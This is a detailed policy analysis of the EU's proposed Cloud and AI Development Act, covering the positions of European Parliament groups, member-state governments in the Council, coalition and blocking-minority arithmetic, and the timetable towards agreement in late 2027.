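The most widely shared complaint is about the national risk assessments in Article 29. Agence Europe's *Contrasting reactions from European Parliament groups to European Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package* reported in June that the EPP, the S&D and the Greens all questioned the system because member states could apply it differently. The article attributes this view to the groups but cites remarks by individual members, and none of the three groups is confirmed to have adopted a position on Article 29.

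Jörgen Warborn, a Swedish EPP member, asked whether the rules would end up differing between countries. Elena Sancho Murillo, a Spanish S&D member, asked how the EU could avoid inconsistent assessments. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, liked the package's general approach but saw a trend towards "renationalisation", in which governments would assess the risks separately and without a common European vision.

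These members could agree that the inconsistency is a problem and still disagree about how to fix it. Parliament could amend the act to require level 2 for hospital records everywhere, which would let American companies with adequate safeguards compete in all 27 countries. It could instead require level 3 everywhere, which would exclude those companies unless the Commission approved the United States. Either amendment would end the inconsistency, so a member who cares mainly about the single market might accept both, but one who wants less dependence on American providers would accept only level 3.

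Parliament could also leave the levels open and change who decides, either by giving the Commission more power over national assessments or by creating the board of national authorities that Warso and Irion propose. Lagodinsky's wish for a common vision suggests he might support one of these options, but he did not endorse either. Governments would probably resist both options where national security is involved, so Parliament may find it easier to fix levels for health, energy and other civilian services than for defence or intelligence.

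### What makes a provider European?

The S&D has the clearest group position on ownership. On the eve of the proposal, it published a roadmap for European public digital infrastructure, which Pisonero Hernández summarised for Agence Europe in *S&D group in European Parliament wants “European ownership criteria”*. The group argued that growing uncertainty in digital cooperation with the United States shows the risk of depending too much on outsiders. It called for trusted European platforms under democratic public governance, public procurement of European technology and long-term funding for semiconductors. To support cloud and AI capacity in Europe, it wanted a registered office in the EU and European ownership to be "essential criteria" for companies.

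The effect of that demand would depend on what Parliament applied it to. If ownership were a condition for every public contract, American companies would lose access even to level 1, where the Commission wants them to be able to compete. That would be a very large change and hard to defend under the EU's trade commitments. If ownership were a condition only for becoming a strategic data centre project or receiving EU money, a hyperscaler could still sell its services to a city but would have to build its data centres without that support.

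The narrower reading fits better with what the S&D's negotiators said. Sancho Murillo, who presented the roadmap as the group's negotiator on technological sovereignty, said the aim was to strengthen European industry, not to exclude American, Asian or other companies. Her colleague Matthias Ecke described sovereignty as having a choice between suppliers. An ownership condition for all public contracts would be hard to reconcile with either remark. But Sancho Murillo also said European data must remain under European jurisdiction, and an American provider cannot easily promise that while the US CLOUD Act applies to it.

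After the Commission presented the package, she doubted that the four levels would reduce dependence and asked for "real incentives" so that European industry could gain a significant market share. The added value criterion in Article 32 may not satisfy her, but she did not say whether she would prefer a higher weight for it, reserved contracts or subsidies.

Renew said on 3 June that the Commission had taken a step when Europe needed a leap (Aziz-Rohlje, 2026, *Tech Sovereignty Package*). It regretted that the Commission had not clearly defined a sovereign cloud. It stressed that vital sectors such as telecoms, energy and public administration should remain under "exclusive European jurisdiction", protected from foreign interference.

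Taken literally, Renew's statement goes well beyond the proposal, which would leave most public administration at level 1 and impose no binding duty on private telecoms and energy companies for now. But Renew also speaks of finding the right balance between openness and autonomy, so it may want exclusive jurisdiction only for the most important systems. It will have to specify which ones in its amendments.

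The S&D's ownership criterion and Renew's jurisdiction criterion would usually give the same result. An American company's Irish subsidiary would fail both. A French company that runs Google's software in its own data centres would meet the ownership criterion, and might meet the jurisdiction criterion if Google had no access to the service. The results could differ for a European-owned provider with a large business in the United States. It would meet the S&D's criterion but might not be under exclusively European jurisdiction, because American authorities might be able to pressure its American branch. The Commission's level 2 already addresses this case with its rule on foreign subsidiaries.

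Three Renew members added their own priorities, which are not necessarily the group's:

- Valérie Hayer, the group's president, was the most positive. She called the package an important first step towards giving more weight to strategic security.
- Christophe Grudler, who coordinates Renew's work in the industry committee, wanted Europe to be able to operate and maintain its critical digital infrastructure without help from other countries, especially in the public sector. He also found the open source proposals too timid. Linux, the open source operating system, runs Europe's data centres, but in his view relying on projects that American or Chinese organisations dominate is not sovereignty.
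- Bart Groothuis, who negotiated the existing Chips Act, argued that the new chips law would mean nothing without CADA, because the two together would create demand for European AI, cloud services and semiconductors. He also wanted to know whether CADA would help Europe build its own large language model.

Addressing Grudler's point would take more than a stronger version of "open source first". A duty to prefer open source would help a ministry avoid being tied to one vendor, but the ministry might still depend on software that foreign companies maintain. He asked the Commission for measures to support European contributions, which would need funding that the act does not provide.

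Groothuis claimed that nobody can train a large language model in the EU today while complying with all existing rules. European companies such as Mistral do develop such models, so his claim is about what the law allows, and it is contested. CADA could give model developers computing time, but it would do little about the legal obstacles he describes because it leaves data protection and copyright law as they are.

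As the Greens' negotiator in 2025, Alexandra Geese pressed for a strict definition of sovereign cloud. On 21 April 2026, at an event in Parliament that she held with an association of small digital companies, she called critical infrastructure's dependence on technology under US jurisdiction a "structural vulnerability", according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Who owns Europe's digital future?*. The remark was one member's and predates the proposal. The Greens' group position on Annex II is unconfirmed.

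The European cloud companies at the event agreed that regulation alone would not change the market and wanted the act to create demand for their services. Michał Kobosko, who had negotiated for Renew on the 2025 report, also took part, so the two groups were listening to the same companies, though they might still vote for different amendments.

### The EPP's position is harder to predict

Aura Salla, a Finnish EPP member, made the sharpest comment on the United States. She called the package's aim laudable but wanted the Commission to say more clearly that the United States, like China, is no longer a trusted partner for Europe's public sector. She also questioned whether the EU-US agreement on data transfers was still valid. Salla belongs to the same national party as Henna Virkkunen, the Commission executive vice-president responsible for the act.

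Her view bears fairly directly on Article 18, because the United States would need an adequacy decision for level 3, and that decision rests on the agreement she doubts. Parliament could make approval harder, for example by requiring its own consent or by listing the countries that may apply, but Salla did not propose either.

The whole EPP may not agree with Salla. According to Geese, the group resisted stricter wording in the 2025 negotiations, though relations with the United States have worsened since those talks began and some members may have changed their minds. Neither Salla nor Warborn spoke for the group, and Salla's comment and Warborn's question about divergent rules are compatible with quite different votes on ownership.

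### The groups that want more, and two without a confirmed line

The Left and the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations group (ESN) both complained that the package did not go far enough. Per Clausen, a Danish member of The Left, wanted a clear action plan for replacing American and other foreign technologies with European ones. Knafo made the general complaint on behalf of ESN. In the reported remarks, neither group said which article it would change.

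The groups that want a stronger text are unlikely to act together, and they may not all vote for it. In the industry committee's vote of June 2025, most members from The Left rejected the report on technological sovereignty, while ESN's members supported it. The Left could again reject a text it considers too weak, alongside members who find it too strict.

The positions of the conservative ECR group and the far-right Patriots for Europe on the act are unconfirmed as of 6 December 2026. Their votes in 2025 give limited guidance. ECR members voted for the committee report and most Patriots abstained, but a non-binding report is easier to support or ignore than CADA, which would impose duties on national governments. Members who want stronger European industry but dislike giving the Commission power over member states would have reasons to vote either way.

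### Data centres divide members along other lines

The S&D and the Greens criticised the Commission for postponing the environmental rating of data centres. Nicolás González Casares, a Spanish S&D member, asked where the sustainability requirements were. Lagodinsky regretted that the energy assessment had disappeared. No EPP or Renew member is confirmed to have made the same complaint.

The two groups could try to add minimum values for energy and water use to Article 11. They could also make a data centre's access to an acceleration zone depend on a future rating. The second option is risky for supporters of fast construction, because another delay to the rating would also delay the zones.

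This dispute is easier to settle than the one over ownership, because Parliament can give each side part of what it wants by adjusting the limit on water use or phasing it in over several years. An ownership rule either lets an American-controlled company bid or does not, although negotiators can still bargain over which contracts it covers.

### What did members hear and say in November?

On 11 November, Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) summarised members' views in one sentence, saying they wanted the act to give Europe greater control over essential technologies and help its own technology industry grow and compete globally. Almost every group that has commented could agree with this, which limits what it reveals about their differences. It would fit both a member who wants to exclude American companies from police databases and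 one who mainly wants cheaper electricity for data centres. It is unconfirmed which members spoke for their groups and which provisions they wanted to change.

A week later, on 18 November, Parliament's research service updated its briefing on the act. It cited the study that the industry committee had requested, which confirmed that American companies dominate almost every major layer of software.

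The briefing's definition of digital sovereignty, taken from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, is broader than the groups' demands. The centre defines it as the ability to act with strategic independence in digital matters "while remaining open and connected to global networks". It has four dimensions: people's rights and skills, competitive markets, secure infrastructure and software, and legitimate governance with global influence. A strict ownership rule could improve security but reduce competition, so members who support such a rule and members who oppose it can both cite the definition.

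Tristan Marcelin of the Members' Research Service wrote both this briefing and the one from December 2025. The stated aim of the December briefing was to inform members and set out choices they might wish to explore. Such papers can influence which questions members ask, but they do not state Parliament's position, which only members can decide, by voting.

### Which coalitions could pass the act?

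Parliament has 720 seats. The exact size of each group on 6 December 2026 is unconfirmed because members have left, been replaced or changed groups during the term. The calculations below use the groups' sizes from July 2024, when the current Parliament first met, so margins of only a few seats are unreliable.

| Group | Seats in July 2024 | Reaction to the package since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
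| EPP | 188 | Individual members worry about divergent assessments; no confirmed line on ownership |
| S&D | 136 | Wants European ownership criteria; members also want a data centre rating |
| Patriots for Europe | 84 | Unconfirmed |
| ECR | 78 | Unconfirmed |
| Renew | 77 | Wants a clear definition and exclusive European jurisdiction for vital sectors |
| Greens/EFA | 53 | Members want common assessments and a data centre rating |
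| The Left | 46 | Wants a plan to replace foreign technology |
| ESN | 25 | Considers the package too weak |

The remaining 33 seats belonged to members without a group or were vacant.

At first reading, a proposal needs only more votes in favour than against, and abstentions do not count. In the January vote on the technological sovereignty resolution, for example, 270 votes would have been enough. Parliament would need a majority of all its members, which is 361, only at a second reading. That number is still a useful test, because a coalition that reaches it can win even with some members absent.

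| Coalition | Seats | Compared with 361 |
|---|---|---|
| EPP, S&D, Renew and Greens | 454 | 93 more |
| EPP, S&D and Renew | 401 | 40 more |
| EPP, S&D and Greens | 377 | 16 more |
| EPP, ECR, Patriots and ESN | 375 | 14 more |
| EPP, ECR and Patriots | 350 | 11 fewer |
| EPP, Renew and ECR | 343 | 18 fewer |
| S&D, Renew, Greens and The Left | 312 | 49 fewer |

The four groups that rewrote the Knafo report are the most obvious coalition for CADA. They could lose more than 90 of their members and still reach the 361 votes needed for an absolute majority. Stieffatre reported that their members were unanimous when the industry committee voted in June 2025. But their agreement depended on vague wording that left the definition of a sovereign cloud to the Commission, and in CADA they have to settle that definition themselves.

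The EPP, S&D and Greens have enough seats to change Article 29 on national assessments without Renew. They would first have to choose between one strict level, one lenient level and stronger central supervision. Renew would probably not oppose the change, since its demand for a clear definition also implies more uniform rules.

A broader ownership requirement would be much harder to pass. With every member present, the S&D, Renew, the Greens and The Left would have 312 votes if they all backed such an amendment, which is far from certain given Renew's emphasis on jurisdiction. If the EPP, ECR and Patriots all voted against, they would have 350 and the amendment would fail. If the Patriots abstained, as most of them did in committee in 2025, the EPP and ECR would have only 266, and the amendment could pass at first reading. ESN and the members without a group might then matter, although the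 mainstream groups would not want to rely on ESN.

The EPP could also split. If 25 of its members shared Salla's distrust of the United States and voted for the amendment, it would pass by 337 to 325 even with the Patriots and ECR against it. But its supporters could then lose the EPP's votes on the whole text, which they would need for a stable majority. The S&D and Greens therefore have good reason to accept a narrower rule, perhaps limited to EU funding or to the most sensitive contracts.

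A coalition to the right of the centre could in theory weaken the sovereignty rules. The EPP, ECR and Patriots are together 11 seats short of an absolute majority of 361, but with normal attendance they would have enough votes at first reading. The Patriots would have to vote for easier access for American companies, and there is no confirmed sign that they want to. ESN, whose votes would take the coalition past 361, has complained that the package is too weak. The same groups might find it easier to agree on looser environmental conditions for data centres. The S&D and Greens together have only 189 seats and would need the EPP or most of the other groups to impose stricter conditions.

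## Where do the member states stand in the Council?

The Council has no confirmed position on the act. Ministers welcomed the sovereignty package in June 2026, and no government has publicly confirmed that it opposes the act as a whole. However, France wants a stronger preference for European suppliers, while Sweden and the Netherlands put more weight on keeping the market open. The more cautious governments are too few and too small to block the act without either Germany or other large states such as Italy and Poland.

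### From June to December

Telecommunications ministers are responsible for the act, according to *Fiche 2* (2026), the Dutch government's assessment of the proposal for its parliament. The detailed work therefore almost certainly falls to the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, which discussed the planned act in 2025. The dates of its meetings on the proposal are unconfirmed, as is whether a progress report or a compromise text from the Irish presidency exists.

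The ministerial meetings are better documented. Heleen Herbert, the Dutch economics minister, described the July meeting in a letter to parliament, *Verslag informele Raden voor Concurrentievermogen 9 en 10 juli & 21 juli* (2026). The Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, lists the October dates in its agenda, *Inbreng schriftelijk overleg (informele) Telecomraad (12 en 13 oktober 2026)* (2026). The meeting on 3 December appears in the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026).

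| Date in 2026 | Ministers | Main subjects | Discussion of the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Telecommunications | Technological sovereignty of public administrations | First exchange of views, no decision |
| 9–10 July (informal) | Internal market and industry | Finance for growing companies, energy prices, the single market | None recorded in the Dutch account |
| 24 September | Internal market and industry | Chips Act 2.0, merger guidelines | Unconfirmed |
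| 12–13 October (informal) | Telecommunications | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 1 December | Telecommunications | Satellite services, security of advanced AI | Unconfirmed |
| 3 December | Internal market and industry | Industrial Accelerator Act, public procurement act | Unconfirmed |

The industry ministers' meetings matter for CADA even if they never discuss it. On 3 December they debated the public procurement act, which may contain its own preference for European products, and the Industrial Accelerator Act, which overlaps with the data centre zones. A government that wants a European preference could pursue it in two negotiations, led by different ministers. It might also give way on Article 32 of CADA if it expected to get the preference in the procurement act.

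Their July meeting touched on electricity, the main obstacle to new data centres. The Irish presidency asked which short-term measures could relieve congested grids and speed up their expansion. The Netherlands wanted to prioritise grid expansion, simplify permits and support users who can shift their demand. The presidency's question concerned industry in general, but data centre zones would depend on the same grids.

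### What did ministers say on 9 June?

Cyprus, which held the presidency until the end of June, chaired the first exchange of views six days after the Commission's proposal. Aerdts (2026), the state secretary for economic affairs, told the Dutch parliament in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* that Cyprus had asked governments how to balance resilience, openness and competitiveness, and where more European cooperation would help. The debate covered public administrations in general and did not go through the act article by article.

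Ministers agreed on the broad aims. The Council reported support for a risk-based approach, open standards and portability, which is a customer's ability to move its data and software to another provider. Governments saw public procurement as a way to create demand for sovereign services. They also wanted administrations to be able to understand, audit and, when necessary, replace their digital systems.

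According to Aerdts, several governments wanted to keep working with reliable partners outside the EU, provided these partners meet European values and norms. The corresponding provision in the act is Article 18, which sets the conditions for approving foreign countries for level 3, and even a close ally might fail them.

Agence Europe's *EU Member States say Tech Sovereignty Package is “moving in the right direction”* reports the ministers' individual remarks. These remarks, made a few days after the proposal when many governments had not finished studying it, show what each minister chose to stress and are not negotiating mandates.

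**Germany.** Karsten Wildberger, the minister for digital transformation, approved of the package's direction but did not want CADA to "add an additional layer of bureaucracy". He did not say which provisions he meant, but several could add administrative work. Each government would have to assess its public activities, designate a data centre zone, supervise cloud providers, adopt a national cloud and AI strategy within a year, and set up centres to promote the use of AI.

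Wildberger was also wary of favouring European companies by law. "Market shares are won; they cannot simply be decreed", he said. He pointed out that Germany had awarded two of its largest cloud contracts to European consortia involving SAP, Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits because they were the most competitive on all criteria. This shows that European companies can win large contracts in open competition, but SAP and Deutsche Telekom are the largest European providers, so it is weak evidence that small ones could do the same.

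**France's** minister delegate for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, wanted to "go further" than the Commission, with a common fund to finance European champions and procurement incentives that guarantee a European preference. Article 32 only gives bidders some extra points, and the act has no investment fund, so France would need substantial amendments.

**Poland.** Dariusz Standerski, the deputy minister of digital affairs, wanted every government to apply "the same standards" in its assessments. Members of the EPP, the S&D and the Greens have raised the same concern in Parliament. His remarks and theirs leave open whether the common standard should be strict or lenient.

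**Sweden.** Erik Slottner, the minister for public administration, said that Europe would not break off relations with the United States. He said American companies knew about European concerns and were looking for ways to keep European data in Europe. He considered it essential that data be "processed in Europe or under European law".

The word "or" makes Slottner's test fairly easy to pass. An American provider with a data centre in Stockholm would pass it, despite the US CLOUD Act. The test is therefore much closer to level 1 than to level 3. He recommended better data portability as protection against a kill switch, so that customers can leave a system they no longer consider safe. Portability helps an authority only if it has some warning before it loses its service.

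Sweden was due to hold a general election in September 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether the government now in office shares his view.

**Spain.** Óscar López, the minister for digital transformation, wanted to balance market freedom and sovereignty. He said Spain wanted to consolidate European autonomy without closing itself off, and many details remained open. Supporters and opponents of a strict ownership rule could both accept that position, so it is hard to infer from it how Spain would vote.

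### What have France and Germany proposed together?

Le Hénanff also announced that France and Germany would present a common definition of a European sovereign cloud and of European AI services. They planned to do so the following week at VivaTech, a technology trade fair held in Paris from 17 to 20 June. Their criteria are unconfirmed as of 6 December 2026, but the announced definition differs in scope from the Commission's system.

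The Commission's levels do not cover AI systems and models, but France and Germany intended to define European AI services as well. If they succeeded, they could ask for the act to cover a ministry's choice of chatbot as well as the servers it runs on. This would respond to the fear that a foreign supplier might suddenly withdraw a model.

The Franco-German plan also included a reference to a definition of a sovereign cloud, while the Commission wrote four sets of criteria instead of a single definition. These approaches are compatible, since France and Germany could, for example, call a service sovereign if it reaches level 3. But if their criteria fell between two levels, providers might have to meet both the EU's rules and a separate Franco-German standard, which is the kind of duplication the act is meant to end.

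A comparison of the final criteria would be most useful on ownership and technology. S3NS, the French-controlled provider that runs Google's software, would count as sovereign under a definition based on ownership, like level 3. A definition that required European control of the software would exclude it, as level 4 probably would. France therefore has a direct interest in which definition is adopted.

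France and Germany differ on procurement, judging by their ministers' remarks. France wants a guaranteed preference for European suppliers, while Germany wants those suppliers to keep competing. Wildberger described the two countries as "perfectly aligned" on technological sovereignty. They may agree on which providers count as sovereign, but they could still disagree about how much public money to reserve for them.

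When journalists asked Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen whether a separate Franco-German approach worried her, she said she welcomed member states working in the same direction. A joint text from two countries with a third of the EU's population would carry weight in the working party, but it has no legal status, and the other 25 governments did not take part in announcing it.

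### The Netherlands

The Dutch government has set out its views in more detail than the ministers did on 9 June. It broadly supports the proposal and wants to treat the whole sovereignty package as one plan in which demand and supply grow together. In its view, the demand CADA creates for cloud and AI services should help sell European chips, and better European chips should in turn support cloud and AI. Herbert traced this approach to a paper the Netherlands circulated on 17 April, before the Commission made its proposal. Dutch priorities for the act had also included a clear European definition of a sovereign cloud.

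The Dutch government likes the proposed "Grand Challenges", a set of priority technological and industrial goals that would steer the act's research projects. It asks who would own and coordinate them, and how the Commission, member states and industry would divide the work. It also says public buyers would have to choose services at the level that matches the risk assessment, although the Commission's text of Article 30(3) does not require a match.

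Dutch policy on data centres could complicate the acceleration zones. Since January 2024, a national rule has barred municipalities from allowing new hyperscale data centres, except in parts of Hollands Kroon and Het Hogeland in the north. The government could designate its zone in one of those areas or choose a site for smaller data centres, but a hyperscale zone elsewhere would require a change to the rule. Electricity is also scarce, and the Dutch regulator recently decided that the government's own data centres would get no priority when grid capacity expands.

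The Dutch position on public purchasing is cautious and strict. The government's 2022 cloud policy treats most foreign countries alike, which leaves Dutch data at risk of access under foreign laws. The government is now revising that policy and exploring a Dutch sovereign cloud for the public sector. It also intends to let public bodies use only sovereign alternatives for generative AI, which would go further than CADA.

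However, some members of the Dutch parliament find their government too hesitant about European preference. In the Tweede Kamer's *Tweeminutendebat Telecomraad (formeel) d.d. 9 juni 2026* (2026), a debate held shortly before the Council meeting, Barbara Kathmann of the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA introduced a motion that described the government's position as reserved compared with that of other member states. The motion also cited the house's earlier support for a "European, unless" principle for digital infrastructure contracts. The result of the vote on it is unconfirmed. Kathmann is a political critic of the government, but her description fits what Aerdts reported from the June Council, where the Netherlands stressed openness, innovation and keeping the economy as open as possible.

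### Italy and the Nordic and Baltic states

Italy has no confirmed position on the act, although its vote could be decisive. Levels 3 and 4 could rule out some of the hybrid services with hyperscalers that Italy now allows for critical public work. That would give the government a reason to ask for more flexible criteria.

The positions of Denmark, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on the proposal are also unconfirmed. Denmark raised questions while it held the Council presidency in 2025, but these do not establish its position. Finland earlier wanted to ensure that new data centres would not mainly benefit foreign companies, but this concerned only one part of the act.

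The parallel negotiation on the Commission's proposal for a second Cybersecurity Act gives some indirect evidence of member states' positions on CADA. The proposal includes a mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from digital supply chains. Pisonero Hernández, in *Mechanism for excluding high risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*, reported that Finland was pleased to be able to go beyond the European rules to protect its communications networks. Sweden supported common European rules because a more voluntary approach to 5G equipment had led to fragmentation. The Netherlands and France wanted a clear link between the cybersecurity proposal and CADA.

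If Finland took the same position on CADA, it might accept common minimum levels as long as it could set higher ones. Sweden's remark shows that a government can be friendly towards American companies and still want binding European rules on suppliers. But a high-risk supplier of network equipment is a different problem from an American cloud provider, so we can't tell from either comment how these countries would vote on ownership.

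Some of these governments also cooperate in the D9+, a group of digitally advanced member states. Its ministers met in Luxembourg on 8 June, and Luxembourg informed the other governments of the results the next day, according to the Council of the EU's agenda note *Outcomes of the D9+ Ministerial meeting (Luxembourg, 8 June 2026)* (2026). The ministers discussed digital sovereignty, simpler rules, competitiveness and protecting children online, but it is unconfirmed whether they have a joint position on CADA.

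### Have national parliaments objected?

Within eight weeks of receiving a proposal in all the official languages, a chamber of a national parliament can send a reasoned opinion arguing that member states should act instead of the EU. If the opinions represent at least a third of the votes allotted to national parliaments, the Commission must review its proposal, although it may keep the text unchanged. The eight weeks will have run out well before December.

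No national parliament is confirmed to have issued a reasoned opinion objecting to CADA. In September, the Austrian Parliament's page on the act listed the proposal but no opinion. Such an objection would have been easiest to make against the Commission's power to replace a government's risk assessment, since this affects how a state organises its own administration. The case against common cloud levels is weaker, because they are supposed to solve the problem of having 27 national schemes.

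Parliaments can also put pressure on their own ministers, as the Dutch parliament has done. On 1 July, the Senate's digital affairs committee asked the government to assess how the proposals in the sovereignty package fit together, and Herbert replied on 1 September. The lower house set a deadline of 29 September for written questions on the government's assessment of CADA, ahead of the October meeting of telecommunications ministers. Neither step binds the Netherlands in the Council, but it is harder for ministers to change position quietly when they expect questions at home.

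### How has Ireland handled the act?

Ireland took over the presidency on 1 July with many other digital laws to negotiate. Its communications minister, Patrick O'Donovan, named the widespread adoption of trustworthy AI as a central priority at an informal meeting in Cyprus before the term began, according to the Irish government's *Minister O’Donovan attends meeting of EU Telecoms Ministers*. Tech Policy Press' *Ireland targets AI omnibus child safety in EU presidency agenda* identified the changes to the EU's AI Act as one of the presidency's most urgent tasks. Without formal adoption of those changes, strict duties for high-risk AI systems would have started on 2 August.

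CADA had no comparable deadline. Ireland intended to make progress on it, but any results are unconfirmed. A slow start would not be unusual for a long, technical proposal that arrived less than a month before the presidency changed hands, especially as the same officials were also working on telecoms networks, cybersecurity and satellites.

Ireland also has more at stake than most countries. The law firm William Fry's *Cloud computing AI and EU cloud control* describes it as Europe's most concentrated data centre market and the EU home of all three American hyperscalers. These companies could lose public contracts across Europe under stricter ownership rules, but faster permits might help them build more data centres if Ireland had enough electricity.

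Critics argue that such interests make Ireland unsuitable to lead the talks. In July, more than 50 academics published an open letter in the *Financial Times* asking Ireland to step aside from digital and tax negotiations during its presidency (The Brussels Times, *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks*, 2026). One of them, Benedetta Brevini of KU Leuven, fears "state capture", in which companies gain so much influence over a government that it no longer decides in its citizens' interest.

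Two companies, understood to be Apple and Microsoft, paid almost 40% of Ireland's corporate tax in 2024, roughly €11 billion. Sixteen of the world's 20 largest technology companies operate in the country, and the sector employs more than 100,000 people. Around the end of September, Google hosted a reception in Brussels to mark the Irish presidency, while protesters stood across the street.

The critics' main evidence comes from the Digital Omnibus, a separate proposal to change the EU's digital laws. On 21 September, the privacy organisation noyb obtained a leaked Irish draft that would let companies train AI on personal data without asking for consent. Member states had removed the AI clause from the main text in June, and Ireland put it back. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, said the draft went further than the Commission's proposal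 and showed that Ireland could not be an honest broker.

A spokesperson for the presidency answered that Ireland was working "with determination" towards an agreement that would reduce burdens on businesses while fully upholding privacy and fundamental rights, but declined to comment on whether Ireland was acting as an honest broker. Barry Colfer of the Institute of International and European Affairs, a Dublin think tank, defended the government. He thought it took the role seriously and said its views on digital rules reflected a division across the EU. The draft supports him to some extent, since Germany and other large member states informally backed the same idea.

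None of this is direct evidence about CADA, and there is no confirmation that Ireland has proposed weaker assurance levels or deliberately delayed the act. A presidency can influence a law by scheduling discussions and writing the drafts, but the result still needs a qualified majority. Delay would be the hardest kind of favouritism to prove, because a full agenda could also explain the delay.

The criticism is more relevant to enforcement, which would continue long after Ireland's presidency ends. For years, privacy campaigners have accused Ireland's data protection authority of being too soft on the companies it supervises for the whole EU. Article 25 of CADA would give an Irish authority a similar role for cloud providers based in Ireland. Governments that share the campaigners' view could ask for joint supervision or for a right to act when the home authority does not.

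### Could the sceptics block the act without Germany?

No government has declared that it will vote against CADA, so any list of sceptics is an assumption. The calculation below starts with Sweden and the Netherlands, which have stressed openness the most, and then adds other states to see when they could block the act. Spain asked only for balance and Poland only for uniform standards. Ireland, Italy, Denmark, Finland and the Baltic states are included only to test the calculation, and none is confirmed to have objections.

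The EU had 450.4 million inhabitants in January 2025, according to rounded Eurostat figures. A blocking group of four or more states must therefore represent over 157.6 million people, unless it has at least 13 members.

| States withholding their votes | Number | Population (millions) | Share of EU | Blocks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Netherlands | 2 | 28.6 | 6.4% | No |
| Sweden, Netherlands, Spain | 3 | 77.7 | 17.3% | No |
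| Sweden, Netherlands, Spain, Ireland | 4 | 83.1 | 18.5% | No |
| Those four and Poland | 5 | 119.6 | 26.6% | No |
| Those five, Denmark, Finland and the Baltic states | 10 | 137.4 | 30.5% | No |
| Those ten and Italy | 11 | 196.3 | 43.6% | Yes |
| Sweden, Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Poland | 5 | 173.1 | 38.4% | Yes |
| Sweden, Netherlands, Spain, Germany | 4 | 161.3 | 35.8% | Yes |

Without Germany, even a group of ten states that included Spain and Poland would be about 20 million people short of the population needed to block. The group could block by adding Italy, which has 58.9 million inhabitants, or by adding any three states, whatever their size, to reach 13 members. Sweden, the Netherlands and Spain could also block if just Italy and Poland joined them, but not with only one of the two.

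Adding Germany, with its 83.6 million inhabitants, would bring Sweden, the Netherlands and Spain about 3.7 million people above the blocking threshold. That margin is too small for the group to lose any of the four. If Ireland replaced Sweden, for example, the group would represent 34.7% of the EU population, too little to block.

Governments that find the act too weak can use the same rule to block it. Germany and France have a combined 152.2 million inhabitants, so they would need two more states with a total population of more than 5.4 million, such as Austria and Luxembourg. If Germany and France agreed on what a sovereign cloud is, the other states would therefore find it difficult to adopt a definition that both rejected.

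## When could the act be agreed and start to apply?

Parliament, the Council and the Commission aim to agree on the act in the last quarter of 2027. This political target has no legal force, but it is the only confirmed date for any of the remaining steps. Earlier EU laws on similar subjects took about that long or less, so the target is realistic. Even if it is met, the act would probably not enter into force until 2028, and some public authorities would have until 2030 to change their cloud provider.

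### The target of late 2027

The target comes from the One Europe, One Market roadmap, a plan to strengthen the EU's single market. The three institutions signed it on 24 April 2026, according to the European Commission's *One Europe, One Market roadmap*. They based it on objectives that national leaders had set in the European Council in March, and promised results by the end of 2027. Regulation Tomorrow's *EU institutions agree roadmap to achieve One Europe, One Market* (2026) calls it "a political and operational commitment". Parliament and the Council promised only to work towards a swift agreement, so missing the date would break no rule.

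An annex to the roadmap sets a target date for agreement on each law. NHO's *Veikartet "One Europe, One Market"*, a page from Norway's main employers' organisation, reproduces the list and gives the fourth quarter of 2027 for CADA. WhosWho.mt's *Metsola hails ambitious roadmap to stronger, more competitive and resilient Europe* reports the same date. "Agreement" probably means the provisional deal at the end of the trilogues, so the formal votes and publication would follow in 2028.

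The institutions chose the date almost six weeks before the Commission published its proposal, so they could not know how hard the final text would be to negotiate. They can still change the date. Under the roadmap (Council of the EU, 2026), they meet every quarter to review progress and update the annex. The Brussels Times' *EU leaders push for historic Single Market overhaul by 2027* (2026) reported on the second review, on 15 October, in which the three presidents set out shared legislative priorities for 2026. It is unconfirmed whether they discussed the date for CADA.

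| Remaining step | Date | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the Economic and Social Committee | Unconfirmed | Key points published |
| Opinion of the Committee of the Regions | Unconfirmed | In preparation |
| Vote in Parliament's lead committee | Unconfirmed | No confirmed timetable |
| Parliament's mandate, with or without a plenary vote | Unconfirmed | No confirmed timetable |
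| General approach in the Council | Unconfirmed | Ministers discussed the act on 1 December |
| First trilogue | Unconfirmed | Needs both mandates |
| Agreement between Parliament and the Council | October to December 2027 | Target in the roadmap |
| Final votes, publication and entry into force | Unconfirmed | Probably five to seven months after a deal, judging by earlier laws |

*Europos ministrų ambicija*, a press release from Lithuania's transport ministry carried by the news agency ELTA, reports that telecommunications ministers discussed how to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers on 1 December. At the same meeting, they reached a common position on a regulation for mobile satellite services. The ministry reports no such result for CADA, and its description suggests that ministers were still discussing the act's general aims rather than a compromise text.

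### What can the advisory committees change?

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) and the Committee of the Regions cannot amend or block the act, and they have little power to delay it. Under Articles 304 and 307 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the institutions can give each committee a deadline of at least a month, after which they can act without its opinion. The committees' influence depends on members of Parliament or governments turning their recommendations into amendments.

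Several of the EESC's recommendations are specific enough for that. On procurement, the committee wants the European added value criterion in Article 32 to carry significant weight, and the 25% target for smaller companies in Article 33 to become a shared requirement. The first request could appeal to the S&D members who want stronger incentives for European suppliers. Governments would resist the second more, since the proposal lets them miss the target without a penalty.

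On data centres, the EESC wants governments to assess the effects on health, employment, energy and water before they designate an acceleration zone. It also wants to oblige network operators to state within six months of a request how much connection capacity they have. Both ideas would help a town judge whether it can support a data centre, but they would be hard to fit into the proposed timetable. A government would have six months to designate its first zone and could spend all of that time waiting for the network operator's answer. If Parliament adopted these recommendations, it would probably have to extend the deadline too.

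The EESC also warns that people and institutions could gradually lose the ability to run the new systems, oversee them and, where necessary, work without them. Andrii Paziuk criticises the proposal on similar grounds. The only remedy in the committee's key points is that employers and trade unions should help design the training in cloud and AI skills.

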